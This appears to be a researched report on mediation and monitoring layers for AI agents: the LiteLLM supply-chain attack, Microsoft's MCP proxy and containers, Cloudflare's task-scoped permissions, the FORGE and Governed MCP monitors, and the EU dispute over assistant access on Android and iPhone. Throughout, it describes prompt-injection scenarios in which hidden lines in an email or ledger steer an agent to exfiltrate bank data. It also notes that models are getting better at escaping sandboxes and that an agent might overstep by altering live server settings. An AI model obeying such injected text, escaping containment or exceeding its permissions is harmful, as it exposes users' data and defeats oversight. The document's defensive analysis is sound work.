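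Users who had locked LiteLLM to a specific version were safe, as were users of its official Docker image, which comes with fixed versions of its components. But FutureSearch found that 88 percent of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM would have accepted a malicious version. Developers who installed one of those packages might not have known that they were using LiteLLM.

Estimates of the harm vary. Mercor, an AI company, confirmed a security incident connected with the malicious LiteLLM versions, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) reports that researchers found large collections of stolen data. Its count of 2,500 organisations may be too high for LiteLLM alone because, according to SOCRadar, the data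 collection began days before the malicious versions appeared.

LiteLLM's maintainers replaced their credentials, paused new releases and published a clean version on 30 March from a rebuilt release system with isolated steps. They also planned to publish with short-lived credentials and to wait before adopting new versions of third-party software. Waiting would have protected LiteLLM from the compromised scanner, but it harmed the companies that Slammer hit, which had left a patch uninstalled for six months. An operator cannot tell in advance whether an update is compromised or fixes a flaw that attackers will exploit.

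The LiteLLM attack could succeed without causing an outage that users would notice. Repairing the fault ends an outage, but stolen keys keep working until each owner replaces them. An attacker inside a mediation layer for agents could also tamper with actions, for example by changing the account number on a payment while showing the user the original.

### Whether one well-defended layer is still safer

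The best argument for a shared layer is that many separate ones would be worse. A large operator can employ specialists around the clock, and when it sees an attack on one customer, it can protect the others. Few hospitals could have found a fault like AWS's in 50 minutes. The worst failures of separately managed systems also attract less attention, because they happen to one organisation at a time.

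The four incidents support the claim about fast repair, but mainly for the operators' own part of it:

| Incident | Time until the operator corrected or withdrew the fault | Time until those affected recovered |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | 78 minutes | About ten days for 99% of machines |
| AWS | 2 hours 37 minutes | About 14½ hours |
| Cloudflare | Just over 3 hours | Just under 6 hours |
| LiteLLM | 40 to 46 minutes | Whenever each owner replaced the stolen keys |

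AWS and Cloudflare ran the broken software on their own machines, so one repair reached nearly everyone. CrowdStrike's software ran on its customers' machines, so the customers did most of the repairs. Repairing a mediation layer on phones or PCs, such as the proxy that Microsoft plans for agents on Windows, would be more like the CrowdStrike case.

A widely shared layer can also be poorly defended. SOCRadar puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 3.4 million a day, yet a single compromised scanner could reach its publishing passwords. LiteLLM's popularity made it a more valuable target before its maintainers had built defences to match. Microsoft and Google can spend far more on security, which strengthens the case for sharing their layers, but AWS and Cloudflare are also large, expert companies, and their shared layers have still failed.

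The earlier arithmetic shows how much more reliable than separate checks a shared layer must be to justify sharing. If harm adds up service by service, any improvement is enough. If harm grows with the square of the number of services that fail together, one check for 100 services can be down for at most about six minutes a year to match separate checks that are each down for nine hours. If 1 percent of the separate checks' downtime has a common cause, the limit rises to about eleven minutes. The AWS disruption alone lasted about 80 times that long. The squared relationship is only an illustration, but for hospitals and payments it is probably more accurate than simple addition.

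Operators can avoid some of this harm without giving up the shared layer. Had CrowdStrike sent its file to 1 percent of the affected machines first and waited for results, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. A staged release creates diversity for a few hours, because a few machines run the new rules while most still run the old ones. Keeping the last working copy of the rules on each machine, as Android does with its list of agents, would have prevented much of Cloudflare's outage if the software had returned to that copy automatically. Neither measure would have stopped AWS's failure, which did not come from a new release, and a staged release helps little against an attacker whose code stays inactive until it has reached every machine. Those cases need a second check with different software and a different owner.

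## Mediation layers built for AI agents on PCs and company networks, 2025 to 2026

Windows now has more than one check on AI agents, but Microsoft designs all of them. It announced a proxy for agents' tool calls in May 2025 and released a public preview that November. In October 2026 it added containers that limit which files and network addresses an agent's code can reach. Neither the proxy nor the containers cover everything an agent can do on a PC. Microsoft also runs Agent 365, a service for managing a company's agents, including those built on rivals' platforms.

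### One tool call through the Windows proxy

The proxy handles calls that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An app's maker offers functions through a program called an MCP server, and any agent that follows the standard can call them. Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) gives the security reasons for using a proxy. MCP's standard authentication method was optional, and developers had written many servers quickly with little security review. In a simple chat program, a prompt injection might leak stored data, but through MCP it could let an attacker run code on the user's computer. A central proxy can apply the same permission rules to every server and give security software one place to watch for attacks.

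Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) describes the preview. Suppose a user asks Anthropic's Claude to find her notes from last week's meetings and summarise them. In outline, this happens:

1. Claude looks in the on-device registry, a list of MCP servers on the PC and elsewhere. By default, the registry shows only servers that have a trusted signature, declare what they need to access and can run in a contained environment.
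2. Claude picks the server for File Explorer, the Windows file manager, and sends its search request to the proxy.
3. The proxy verifies which program is calling and applies the user's permissions and her employer's policies.
4. If Claude has not used her files before, Windows asks for her consent.
5. The server searches the files from a separate Windows session, under its own account, and returns the result through the proxy.
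6. The proxy logs the interaction.

The separate session keeps the server away from the user's passwords, settings and open windows, but not from the internet. In the preview, consent to read files applies to the whole app the user is working in, according to Microsoft's documentation. If she lets Claude read her files through one server, every other server Claude uses can read them too. The May 2025 design called for separate approval for each pair of agent and tool, down to individual resources.

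Several of these protections depend on settings:

| Part | How far it is compulsory |
|---|---|
| Agent features as a whole | Off until the user turns them on; employers can disable them |
| Proxy | Handles all traffic between agents and servers in the registry |
| Packaging and signing | Required by default; developers and administrators can choose looser rules |
| Containment | Compulsory for fully packaged servers; unavailable for those in the simpler "MCP bundle" format |
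| Consent | Required by default the first time an agent wants sensitive files, apps or other resources |

Microsoft's *Preparing for what’s next* (2025) presents the looser rules as a way to test servers that don't yet meet every requirement. A separate setting, also for testing, lets MCP bundles run with fewer protections.

Agents can also act outside the registry, which Microsoft's documentation describes as prerelease software. Microsoft presents the registry as a convenient and safer way to find tools, not as the only route to them. In Agent Workspace, an agent gets its own desktop and operates ordinary programs as a person would. Coding agents often run commands directly. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* gives the example of a coding agent that runs in the user's own session, where its tool calls "can run inside containers". The proxy therefore comes close to complete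 mediation for only one kind of traffic.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) cover some of what the proxy misses, including code that an agent writes and runs itself. The developer lists the files and network destinations that a task needs, and the operating system enforces the list. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, the company's October 2026 announcement, gives the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent may change the site's code and read the live server's settings, but not alter those settings. The agent might try to alter them to finish faster, which could break the site. The container is designed to block any such attempt, because the agent cannot edit the list.

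Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes two main forms of containment. Process isolation restricts a program inside the user's own session and is fast enough for coding. Session isolation gives the agent a separate account, keeps it away from the user's desktop, clipboard and keyboard, and lets Windows record which actions were the agent's. Microsoft acknowledges research showing that language models are getting better at escaping such restrictions, so it is working on very small virtual machines that the processor's hardware helps to isolate. These were still experimental in October, according to CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026).

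The proxy receives the tool's name and details, so it can distinguish a search from a deletion. A container restricts access to a file or an address whichever program attempts it, but has little information about the purpose. CodeReport Global points out that MXC cannot control whether an agent signed in to GitHub or a cloud service may change something there. If the agent moving a meeting ran in a container that allowed connections to the mail service, the container would not distinguish a reply to the supplier from a message to a thief.

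MXC is also optional for the agent's maker. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) lists OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw among the agents that supported it in October 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Code and Perplexity among those expected to follow. An agent whose maker has not adopted MXC runs without its restrictions, though something else on the PC may restrict it. Microsoft said in June that employers could require MXC through Intune, its device management service. In October it said Intune policies for the containers most of these agents use would come "soon".

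Microsoft has done more to prevent lock-in here than with the registry. The MXC library is open source and also works on macOS and Linux, though not every form of containment is available on each system. Microsoft publishes the rule format and does not change released versions. A developer could therefore move much of their work to another operating system, but would still depend on that system's maker to enforce the rules.

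### Agent 365 and rivals' agents

By November 2026, companies had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, which launched that May, according to Microsoft (2026). The service lists a company's agents, their owners and the tools they use. It can import agents from platforms such as Salesforce and Amazon without changes to their code. Microsoft is also giving these agents identities in Entra, its service for managing logins. The list includes agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Microsoft expected to finish the rollout in December.

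If an agent with its own identity starts behaving dangerously, a company can cut off its access without locking out the employee who uses it. For some platforms, Microsoft has also replaced stored passwords with temporary credentials. This removes a weakness, because the attackers in the LiteLLM case were after long-lived passwords.

On PCs, Agent 365 is meant to supply rules that MXC and other software enforce. It does not check every action itself. In *Build 2026* (2026), Microsoft scheduled a preview of this connection for July, but the October announcement still described Agent 365's control of agents on PCs as coming soon. In November, Microsoft announced more features for finding and containing such agents. Companies need to find them because employees can run agents that the company never registered.

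Windows is therefore still far from having one layer that every action must pass through. The proxy, the containers and other companies' platforms each enforce rules over part of what agents do. The rules are set in fewer places than they are enforced, because administrators increasingly use Agent 365, Entra and Intune to set them and to manage identities. A faulty rule in these tools, or an attacker with an administrator's account, could affect agents that share no other software. On some platforms, Agent 365 also shows what people asked an agent to do, what it did and which models it used. Microsoft competes with many of the companies whose agents' activity it records, so customers and rivals have reason to want limits on how it uses those records.

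### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

A company can also build its mediation layer around its network. In August 2026, Cloudflare published a design for this that others can follow, though it is not a finished product. In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock argues that most access controls assume a person who works at human speed and keeps the same account for years. An agent may exist for only ten minutes and still copy a whole database, so his design ties permissions to a single task.

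A policy owner writes a template for each kind of task. When a task starts, the system calculates the most that the agent may do:

C₀ = T ∩ U ∩ S ∩ R

Here *T* is what the template permits, *U* is what the person who started the task may do, *S* is what the agent service may do, and *R* is what the company and the owners of the data allow. An action has to be in all four sets. The agent's credential expires with the task, and its permissions can only shrink along the way:

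C₀ ⊇ C₁ ⊇ C₂ ⊇ …

Silverlock calls the mechanism that shrinks them the Trust Ratchet. In his example, a finance team's agent fetches a report from a payment processor every night, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the team. It may also contact the processor's support desk. The report is confidential, so before the agent can read it, the system closes the routes to the processor and its support desk. The agent then finds a hidden instruction in one ledger to attach the full account history to a support request. The program that passes on the agent's tool calls refuses the request, and the network would refuse a direct connection. The summary can contain only totals and a status, so the agent cannot hide the account history there.

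This is a more flexible version of Schneider's rule against sending any message after reading a file, because the policy names which routes close and which stay open. Silverlock still expects broad rules to block harmless work too, especially at first. Nobody can restore a lost permission during the task, even if the refusal was a mistake, so a person has to authorise a new task. He prefers this to frequent approval requests, which he says people learn to click through, as they did with Windows' User Account Control prompts.

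The tool-call check and the network check should fail independently where possible, so that a bug in one does not disable the other. But both need the same rules and record of which permissions the agent has lost. Silverlock calls this shared part a "common dependency" and requires it to fail closed. The system must also withhold confidential data until every checkpoint confirms the agent's new limits. The task can therefore halt if one checkpoint stops responding, and every agent that relies on the shared part can halt if that part fails.

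Silverlock suggests that a programmable network platform could host all the active controls, and Cloudflare sells such a platform. The design does not require a single supplier, but a company that bought everything from Cloudflare would expose its agents to outages like the one in November 2025.

Silverlock acknowledges gaps in the design. The network often cannot inspect encrypted traffic, an MCP server run by another company has its own outside connections, and an approved recipient could be compromised. He also does not think anyone can yet build a complete solution for an agent that serves several people with different permissions. If Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not, the agent's answer to Alice can leak them to Bob. Limiting the agent to what both may see is safer but makes it less useful to Alice.

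### A monitor that traces where information came from

Researchers have built monitors that judge an action by its history. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* presents FORGE, which records each message, tool call and result, along with the earlier events that may have influenced it. Its users write rules in Datalog, a language originally developed for databases. One rule reads, in ordinary logical notation:

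Deny(*a*) ← ExternalSend(*a*) ∧ Tainted(*a*) ∧ HasSecret(*a*)

FORGE blocks an action if it sends something outside and depends, directly or through any number of earlier steps, on both untrusted input and secret data. In the meeting example, this rule would stop the assistant from forwarding the bank correspondence but allow an ordinary reply to the supplier, as long as the assistant had read nothing secret. Ahn and Lee's monitor might have withheld both messages. However, FORGE treats everything in the model's conversation as a possible influence on its next message, so once the assistant has read both the supplier's email and the bank correspondence, FORGE would block even a harmless reply.

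The researchers compared FORGE with agents that had only instructions or other defences in their prompts:

| Test | Prompt only | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Successful thefts of a secret file, 5 trials | 5 | 0 |
| Unauthorised uses of a US drug regulator's data, 15 trials | 40 | 0 |
| Successful attacks in AgentDojo, a security benchmark | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed when nobody attacked | 83.7% | 62.5% |
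| Airline customer service tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |

With FORGE, agents completed about a quarter fewer tasks in AgentDojo. They did better in airline customer service, perhaps because FORGE explains its refusals and agents can correct their mistakes. FORGE typically made a decision in less than a millisecond in the customer service tests. In the file-theft tests, it made runs 35 to 104 percent longer, partly because agents tried again after a refusal.

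FORGE's guarantee that agents obey the written rules holds only if it intercepts every relevant action and has accurate facts about each one. It cannot guarantee that the rules are right. People who don't know Datalog can have a language model translate their instructions into it, but the model may drop a condition or invent one, so someone has to check the translation.

### Governed MCP and the 59 paths

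Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, puts the check in the kernel of an experimental operating system, Anima OS, where an agent cannot simply skip it. A tool call passes through six stages:

1. The kernel checks that the request has the right form.
2. It checks whether an agent with this level of trust may use the tool.
3. It limits how often the agent may call.
4. It searches the request for known signs of prompt injection.
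5. A language model judges whether the action is dangerous.
6. The kernel applies twelve general rules, such as a ban on opening certain system files.

Son at first claimed that the kernel checked all of 123 paths by which an agent could affect the system. He then rebuilt the test, counted 59 paths and withdrew the claim:

| Kind of path | Total | Checked | No check needed | Not yet checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
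| Functions for programs in the sandbox | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct requests to the kernel | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| All | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

The kernel checks 73 percent of all paths, or 88 percent (43 of 49) excluding paths that only read descriptions or touch nothing protected. Mediation is incomplete by either measure, and Son plans to add checks to the remaining six. His count is more informative than a claim that "all" calls go through a proxy, because it shows what "all" includes. Microsoft has published no comparable count for Windows.

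The system relies heavily on its language model to detect dangerous calls. In a test of 101 calls that Son labelled himself, the full system stopped 30 of 37 dangerous calls and wrongly blocked 9 of 64 harmless ones. Without the model, it stopped only 10 dangerous calls. But the model makes it hard to meet Anderson's 1972 requirement that a check be small enough to analyse completely. Son's kernel has about 194,000 lines of code, and the model has about seven billion parameters.

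The model also creates a bottleneck. Each judgment takes about 0.358 seconds and the kernel makes one at a time, so it can approve roughly 2.8 calls a second. Ten agents each making a call every two seconds would need five judgments a second, and the queue would keep growing. If the model stops working, the kernel refuses every tool call on the machine.

### Who controls each layer

"Undocumented" in this table means that the makers' announcements, papers and documentation discussed above do not settle the point.

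| System | Who writes the rules | Who can read them | Who can change them without notice | When the layer is down | Moving logs and rules to a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows proxy and registry | Microsoft; users and administrators choose settings | Main requirements are public; full rules undocumented | Microsoft reserved the right to change requirements; duty to give notice undocumented | Undocumented | Administrators can read logs; transfer undocumented |
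| MXC | Developers; administrators' control still arriving | Format is public; users' view of an agent's limits undocumented | Developers, for their own agents; duty to give notice undocumented | Undocumented | Rules partly portable to macOS and Linux; logs undocumented |
| Agent 365 | Customers' administrators, within Microsoft's options | Administrators; employees' access undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented |
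| Agent Access Model | Company policy owners and data owners | Operators and auditors | Policy owners, for future tasks only; notice to staff undocumented | Fails closed | Open log formats suggested; no common format for rules |
| FORGE | Its operator, possibly using a language model | Its operator; others' access undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Other Datalog engines could be used; logs undocumented |
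| Governed MCP | The system's developer and whoever deploys it | Code is public; the model's judgments are not written rules | Undocumented; the system does not yet verify its model | Fails closed | Code is public; log transfer undocumented |

The harm researchers have measured here, such as the five thefts in FORGE's tests, comes from too little mediation. The dangers of concentration come instead from who controls the rules and what depends on them. There is no known outage of the Windows proxy or MXC on the scale of the CrowdStrike crash, and no known case of Microsoft using either against a rival. This is weak reassurance, because the proxy's preview was off by default and MXC had been generally available for only two months by early December 2026.

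A hospital that wanted to run agents on Windows would need to know whether the proxy allows or blocks calls when it fails. Microsoft's method for repairing PCs that cannot start would not help if the PC started normally but the proxy blocked every call.

Revocation is the clearest opening for capture. Microsoft requires agents to carry a trusted signature and says it can revoke and block those that are malicious or "poorly behaved". Microsoft needs a fast way to stop malware, and it may be just as urgent to stop an agent that deletes people's files by mistake. But "poorly behaved" could also describe an agent that makes too many requests or ignores Microsoft's preferred way of doing something. Microsoft can block agents that compete with its Copilot, and it has not explained how a developer could appeal.

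## The dispute over who mediates AI assistants on phones, 2025 to 2026

Microsoft has not explained how a developer could appeal if Windows blocked its agent. The European Commission has begun to settle similar questions for Android phones under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). In July 2026 it ordered Google to give rival AI assistants the same access to Android that Gemini has. Apple wants rivals on the iPhone to act only through an AI intermediary that Apple builds. The Commission has not accepted that plan, and Apple has withheld its new assistant, Siri AI, from iPhones in the EU.

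### What an assistant needs from a phone

To move a meeting, an assistant has to read mail, send a reply, and keep running while the user does something else. The user also has to be able to summon it. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a Q&A about the Android decision (Alphabet is Google's parent company), sorts 11 features into four groups based on needs like these. Google may limit five of the features to certified assistants.

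| Group | Feature | What it lets an assistant do | Certification allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button or navigation bar | Open on top of the current app | No |
| Invocation | Always-on hotword | Wake at a spoken phrase, even with the screen off | No |
| Context | Central access to app data | Search data that apps keep on the phone and share with assistants | Yes |
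| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Make suggestions without being asked | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Actions | Structured integration | Call functions that apps offer, such as "send a message" | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Operate apps in a separate virtual window | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Change settings, such as turning off Bluetooth | Yes |
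| Resources | Google's on-device models | Use AI models already installed on the phone | No |
| Resources | Its own on-device models | Install and run other models on the phone | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Work while the user is doing something else | No |

Google had kept many of these features almost entirely for itself. "Hey Google" woke Google's assistants, and no rival could have an equivalent phrase. Only Google's services could use ComputerControl, Android's framework for screen automation. Gemini could also call app functions and make unprompted suggestions, such as showing a flight number when the user's partner asked for it in a message.

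An assistant needs all four groups. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary on the decision, a gap at any single stage makes fair competition unrealistic. In a hypothetical example, if Gemini succeeded 98 percent of the time at each of four stages, it would complete 0.98⁴, or about 92 percent, of its tasks. A rival that was just as good at three stages but succeeded only half the time at the fourth would complete 0.98³ × 0.5, or about 47 percent, and users would probably conclude that its AI was worse.

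### Article 6(7) and its exception

Article 6(7) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper to let other companies use, free of charge, the same features of its operating system that its own services use. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* stresses that the article does not prohibit any product. A gatekeeper can launch any product in the EU if it gives competitors equivalent access.

The article makes an exception for "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to stop this access from compromising the integrity of the gatekeeper's operating system, virtual assistant or other features, but the gatekeeper has to justify them.

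The Commission first interpreted "integrity" narrowly, in a March 2025 decision that told Apple how to make iPhones work with other companies' watches, headphones and similar devices. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission concluded that the DMA's drafters had considered and rejected adding cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for restrictions. It also held that a gatekeeper could not exclude other companies merely because it did not trust them, since nobody else can verify a feeling of trust.

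That reading suits headphones better than assistants. If a hidden instruction leads an assistant to forward the user's bank correspondence, Android itself may be intact and working correctly. On a narrow reading, nothing has damaged the operating system's integrity, although the user has suffered the harm that a mediation layer is supposed to prevent. Other EU laws on data protection and product security still apply, but they mostly hold companies responsible, often after the harm has occurred.

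### The Android decision of 16 July 2026

The Commission used a procedure called specification, in which it sets out how a gatekeeper must comply without deciding whether the gatekeeper has broken the law. The decision therefore carries no fine, but it is binding, as the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains. The decision matters to many people because about 60 percent of mobile users in the EU have an Android device.

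Google must provide the 11 features free of charge on all Android devices, including those from other manufacturers. It may not burden rivals with extra settings or steps, or reserve a feature for the user's default assistant. When Google adds a function to one of these features for its own services, it must give rivals the function at the same time. The decision leaves the technical design to Google.

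| Deadline | What Google has to do |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Publish draft terms for certification and consult on them |
| 1 May 2027 | Publish the final terms and start accepting applications |
| 1 August 2027 | Provide the features, in Android 18 |
| 1 August 2028 | Let several assistants listen for their own hotwords at once, in Android 19 |

John Gruber, in Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), called the scope of these demands "breathtaking". He objected most to letting several assistants listen constantly and run in the background indefinitely. He also argued that Google could apply no checks to them, which overlooks the certification rules. The Commission describes milder terms for background running, with rivals getting the same access as Google's apps under "transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory rules". Google can therefore presumably limit how much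 battery an assistant uses if the same limit applies to Gemini.

Gruber thought the most likely outcome was that Google would build all this and no major assistant would use it. He compared this to Apple's extensive work to allow other companies' browser engines on iPhones in the EU, where none had appeared. The comparison is a fair warning about building products for one region, but an AI company with an assistant on Android already has most of what it needs, whereas a browser maker had to adapt an entire engine for the iPhone. Gruber also thought Google might remove Gemini's deeper functions from European phones, so that every assistant had equally little access.

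### Certification, suspension and consent

Google may set privacy, security and integrity conditions for the five restricted features, but no commercial ones. An assistant's maker applies, and Google or an independent certifier has four weeks to decide. The criteria that Wolters Kluwer quotes require an assistant to have "advanced reasoning capabilities" and be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". They also require its developer to keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems and have procedures for monitoring the assistant's resilience.

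This gives a platform owner a say over its competitors' products before users can have them, as Apple's notarization does for apps from other stores. The conditions cover the developer's conduct as well as the software, which makes sense because an assistant's behaviour may change with every new model. The Commission does not say in its answers whether Gemini must meet the same conditions.

Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that can cause immediate harm to users. It needs a power like this because an attacker who gained control of an assistant could send thousands of messages before a court could act. Wolters Kluwer objects that the decision sets no standard for this evidence, and that Google's automated detection of harmful apps has a record of false alarms. A mistaken suspension would cut the assistant off from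 the apps and settings of all its EU users at once while Gemini kept working, and some users who switched would not come back.

Independent certifiers only partly reduce Google's control, because Google approves them, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. A developer who thinks Google has excluded a competitor must therefore first complain to somebody Google chose, though the Commission will monitor how Google carries out the decision.

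An assistant needs the user's explicit consent for each feature, so users can install a rival assistant and still deny it access to their screen. It is unclear from the Commission's answers whether users could also give an uncertified assistant the five restricted features at their own risk, much as Android's advanced flow lets them install an unregistered app. If they cannot, they can only narrow what Google has allowed.

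The choice of the five features is also odd. If the user agrees, an assistant without a certificate can receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen, but it may not be able to switch off Bluetooth. A live view of the screen can reveal the user's messages, bank balance and medical results. Certification protects users better against an assistant that acts wrongly than against one that watches too much of what they do.

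### What changed after the April draft

The European Commission published draft measures on 27 April 2026. Its *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026) summarises them, and Wolters Kluwer compares them with the final text.

| | April draft | July decision |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 13 | 11 by the Commission's count, 12 by Wolters Kluwer's |
| Certification | None | Allowed for five features |
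| Main deadlines | Early 2027 | August 2027, with one feature in August 2028 |
| Technical form | Often a specified programming interface | Often only the ability that rivals must receive |
| Google's progress reports | Public versions of all of them | Public version of the final report on each feature; others if the Commission asks |

The number of features fell mainly because the Commission merged some. Unprompted suggestions are now part of context-aware intelligence, and access to Gmail, Calendar and some other Google apps now comes under structured integration.

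Certification is the larger change. In its 2025 Apple decision, the Commission wrote that deciding which companies benefit from Article 6(7) "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper". Sixteen months later, it let Google partly decide which companies get the features that matter most to a rival assistant. Wolters Kluwer calls this a blatant contradiction and thinks the Commission probably now considers AI agents more dangerous than connected devices.

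If so, the Commission has good grounds. An assistant with a security flaw can do more harm than headphones with one, because it can send emails. Researchers have repeatedly misled agents with hidden text, and a user who taps "allow" cannot judge how well her assistant resists it. The criticism of how the Commission will check Google's decisions is stronger. Anybody can test whether a documented programming interface gives Gemini and a rival the same response, but deciding whether an assistant is "adequately hardened" requires judgment, and a reviewer who wants to delay a competitor can always ask for more evidence.

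Wolters Kluwer borrows a distinction from a 1984 article on how the US Congress supervises government agencies. Under "fire alarm" oversight, outsiders watch and complain when something goes wrong. Under "police patrol" oversight, the authority looks for problems itself, which takes more resources. The Commission has made it harder for outsiders to raise the alarm by publishing fewer reports and specifying fewer interfaces. It will therefore have to do more of the monitoring itself, with a small staff and against a company that knows Android far better than it does.

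### Google's appeal

On 29 September 2026, Google announced appeals against both decisions that the Commission adopted on 16 July, the one on Android and a separate one that requires it to share search data with rival search engines and AI chatbots. Google filed the cases at the EU's General Court in Luxembourg, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. It objects that the Android decision would "weaken vital security protections", in a statement quoted in Schwartz's *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (2026). Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports that Google also argues Android is already open to other services.

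Most of Google's public argument concerns the search data. *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (Sood, 2026) reports that the company's competition director warned of "irreversible harm" if rivals received people's questions about illness or relationships without enough protection. That objection does not directly apply to assistants, which act for a user who has chosen them.

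An appeal to the General Court does not automatically suspend a decision. Unless the court orders a suspension, Google still has to publish its draft certification terms by 1 February 2027.

### Apple's argument for an intermediary

Apple opposed the April draft, although it concerned only Android, because the Commission might later ask the same of the iPhone. In its response, Apple (2026) argued that only the operating system can enforce protections across a whole phone. The operating system can decide what each app sees, keep passwords and other sensitive screens out of any capture, and limit an app to the data it needs for its current task. Those protections do not cover an app that has raw access to the screen, the microphone and other apps' data. Encryption, for example, does not help against a program that already has permission to read the decrypted text.

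Apple described several ways in which people could abuse such access:

- An app could record more than the user intended. In 2017 a Burger King television advertisement deliberately used the words "OK Google" to set off viewers' smart speakers.
- An app could build a profile of the user. Even the list of apps on a phone can be distinctive enough to identify its owner.
- An assistant that can draw over other apps could place a false login page on top of a banking app, copying the design from a screenshot.
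- A hidden instruction could turn an honest assistant against its user.

Apple thought consent was a poor safeguard against these risks, because people cannot keep track of many permanent permissions that affect one another. It also predicted that app makers would stop sharing data on the phone if they could not control who received it.

Its alternative was a "trusted OS agent". A rival assistant would ask Apple's agent to search the user's mail or operate her apps, rather than doing so itself. The agent would carry out the request if it was safe and matched what the user wanted. The rival would keep equivalent screen space and equivalent ways for the user to summon it.

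Much of this is sound. It applies the principle of least privilege. An intermediary that could give an assistant only the fact that Friday at ten is free, without sharing the calendar, would protect the user better than a consent screen. The July decision also met some of Apple's objections by adding certification, but not its objections about microphones and screens.

Apple's argument is weakest where it moves from the dangers of assistants in general to the dangers of other companies' assistants. Apple supported its warning with two incidents from early 2026. In one, researchers showed that a single click could make Microsoft's Copilot send out a user's personal data. In the other, excessive default permissions on Google's Vertex AI platform let a compromised model reach surrounding data and resources. Both products came from large platform companies, which Apple elsewhere describes as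 having the right incentives to protect users. The incidents support testing every assistant, including the platform owner's.

### The delay of Siri AI

On 8 June 2026, Apple announced Siri AI and said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) that European users would get it on the Mac and the Vision Pro headset, but not with the new versions of the iPhone and iPad software. Apple renamed the intermediary the Trusted System Agent and said it had offered to launch Siri AI in the EU while introducing the agent over 18 months. It complained that the Commission had accepted none of its proposals.

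Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that Apple had been unable to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards, and had instead asked for an exemption of at least 18 months. "That's not an option", he said at a press conference, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*. In a written answer to citizens, the Commission added that an exemption would be illegal and might entrench Apple in a new market.

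The "gradual rollout" and the "exemption" seem to refer to the same 18 months, when Siri AI would have had access that no rival had and its users would have got used to an assistant that knew their habits. Apple has a case that it cannot build a safe intermediary quickly. But it could also have delayed Siri AI until the intermediary was ready, and its refusal to launch now has roughly that effect.

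Pixel Envy finds Apple's warnings somewhat hollow because Siri AI will run on European Macs, where other companies' programs have long had wide access. The legal explanation is that Apple's duties under the DMA cover iOS and iPadOS but not macOS. Apple could add that people keep more personal information on their phones. But if assistants from several companies work on Macs without serious harm, it will be harder to argue for a compulsory intermediary on phones.

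The two sides also disagree about what Apple proposed. Gruber (2026) quotes a *Financial Times* report of 1 July that Apple first raised the idea in November 2025, had not built the agent and wanted assurances before it started. A Commission official told the newspaper that the contacts had been limited and that Apple had supplied only a general concept. In Gruber's account, Apple sent a team with engineers to Brussels, asked whether the agent would comply, and was told, in effect, to build it first. Apple told reporters in June that its proposal had been quite detailed.

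Gruber believes Apple, partly because it spoke on the record and the official did not. But Regnier had also spoken on the record, and the Commission published much the same claim. Apple has released no technical description that would settle the matter. The Commission refused a request, titled *DMA compliance assessment of Apple's "Siri AI"*, for its correspondence and meeting notes.

Both accounts may be partly true, because the procedure makes a stand-off more likely. According to Pixel Envy's *Apple’s ‘Trusted System Agent’ Proposal Has Not Actually Been Built*, the Commission official contrasted Apple with Google, whose changes to Android had led to a formal consultation on how to comply. A company that launches first gets detailed guidance but risks having to rebuild its product, while one that asks first may get no firm answer, because the Commission wants to hear from competitors,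 who cannot comment on a product that does not exist.

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, spoke by video on 30 June, according to *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026). In mid-August, Gruber still treated the dispute as unresolved and doubted that Apple would ever accept for the iPhone what the Commission had ordered for Android.

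### What a Trusted System Agent would concentrate

Suppose our user has an iPhone and asks a rival assistant to move her meeting. Based on what Apple has published, the rival would probably make its three requests to Apple's agent. The agent would read the mail and calendar itself and return the information it identified as necessary for the rival.

To do this, the agent has to read the supplier's email, including any hidden line about the bank correspondence. Because the agent is also an AI system, that line could mislead it just as it could mislead the rival. It would then be a confused deputy with access to everything on the phone. In its response, Apple warns that the risks of unpredictable AI systems are only partly understood and calls for "deterministic" safeguards, which always treat the same case in the same way. Yet it proposes an "AI-native" agent to provide the protection. Apple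 could put fixed rules around the agent, such as never sending bank documents to a new address, but security would then depend largely on those rules.

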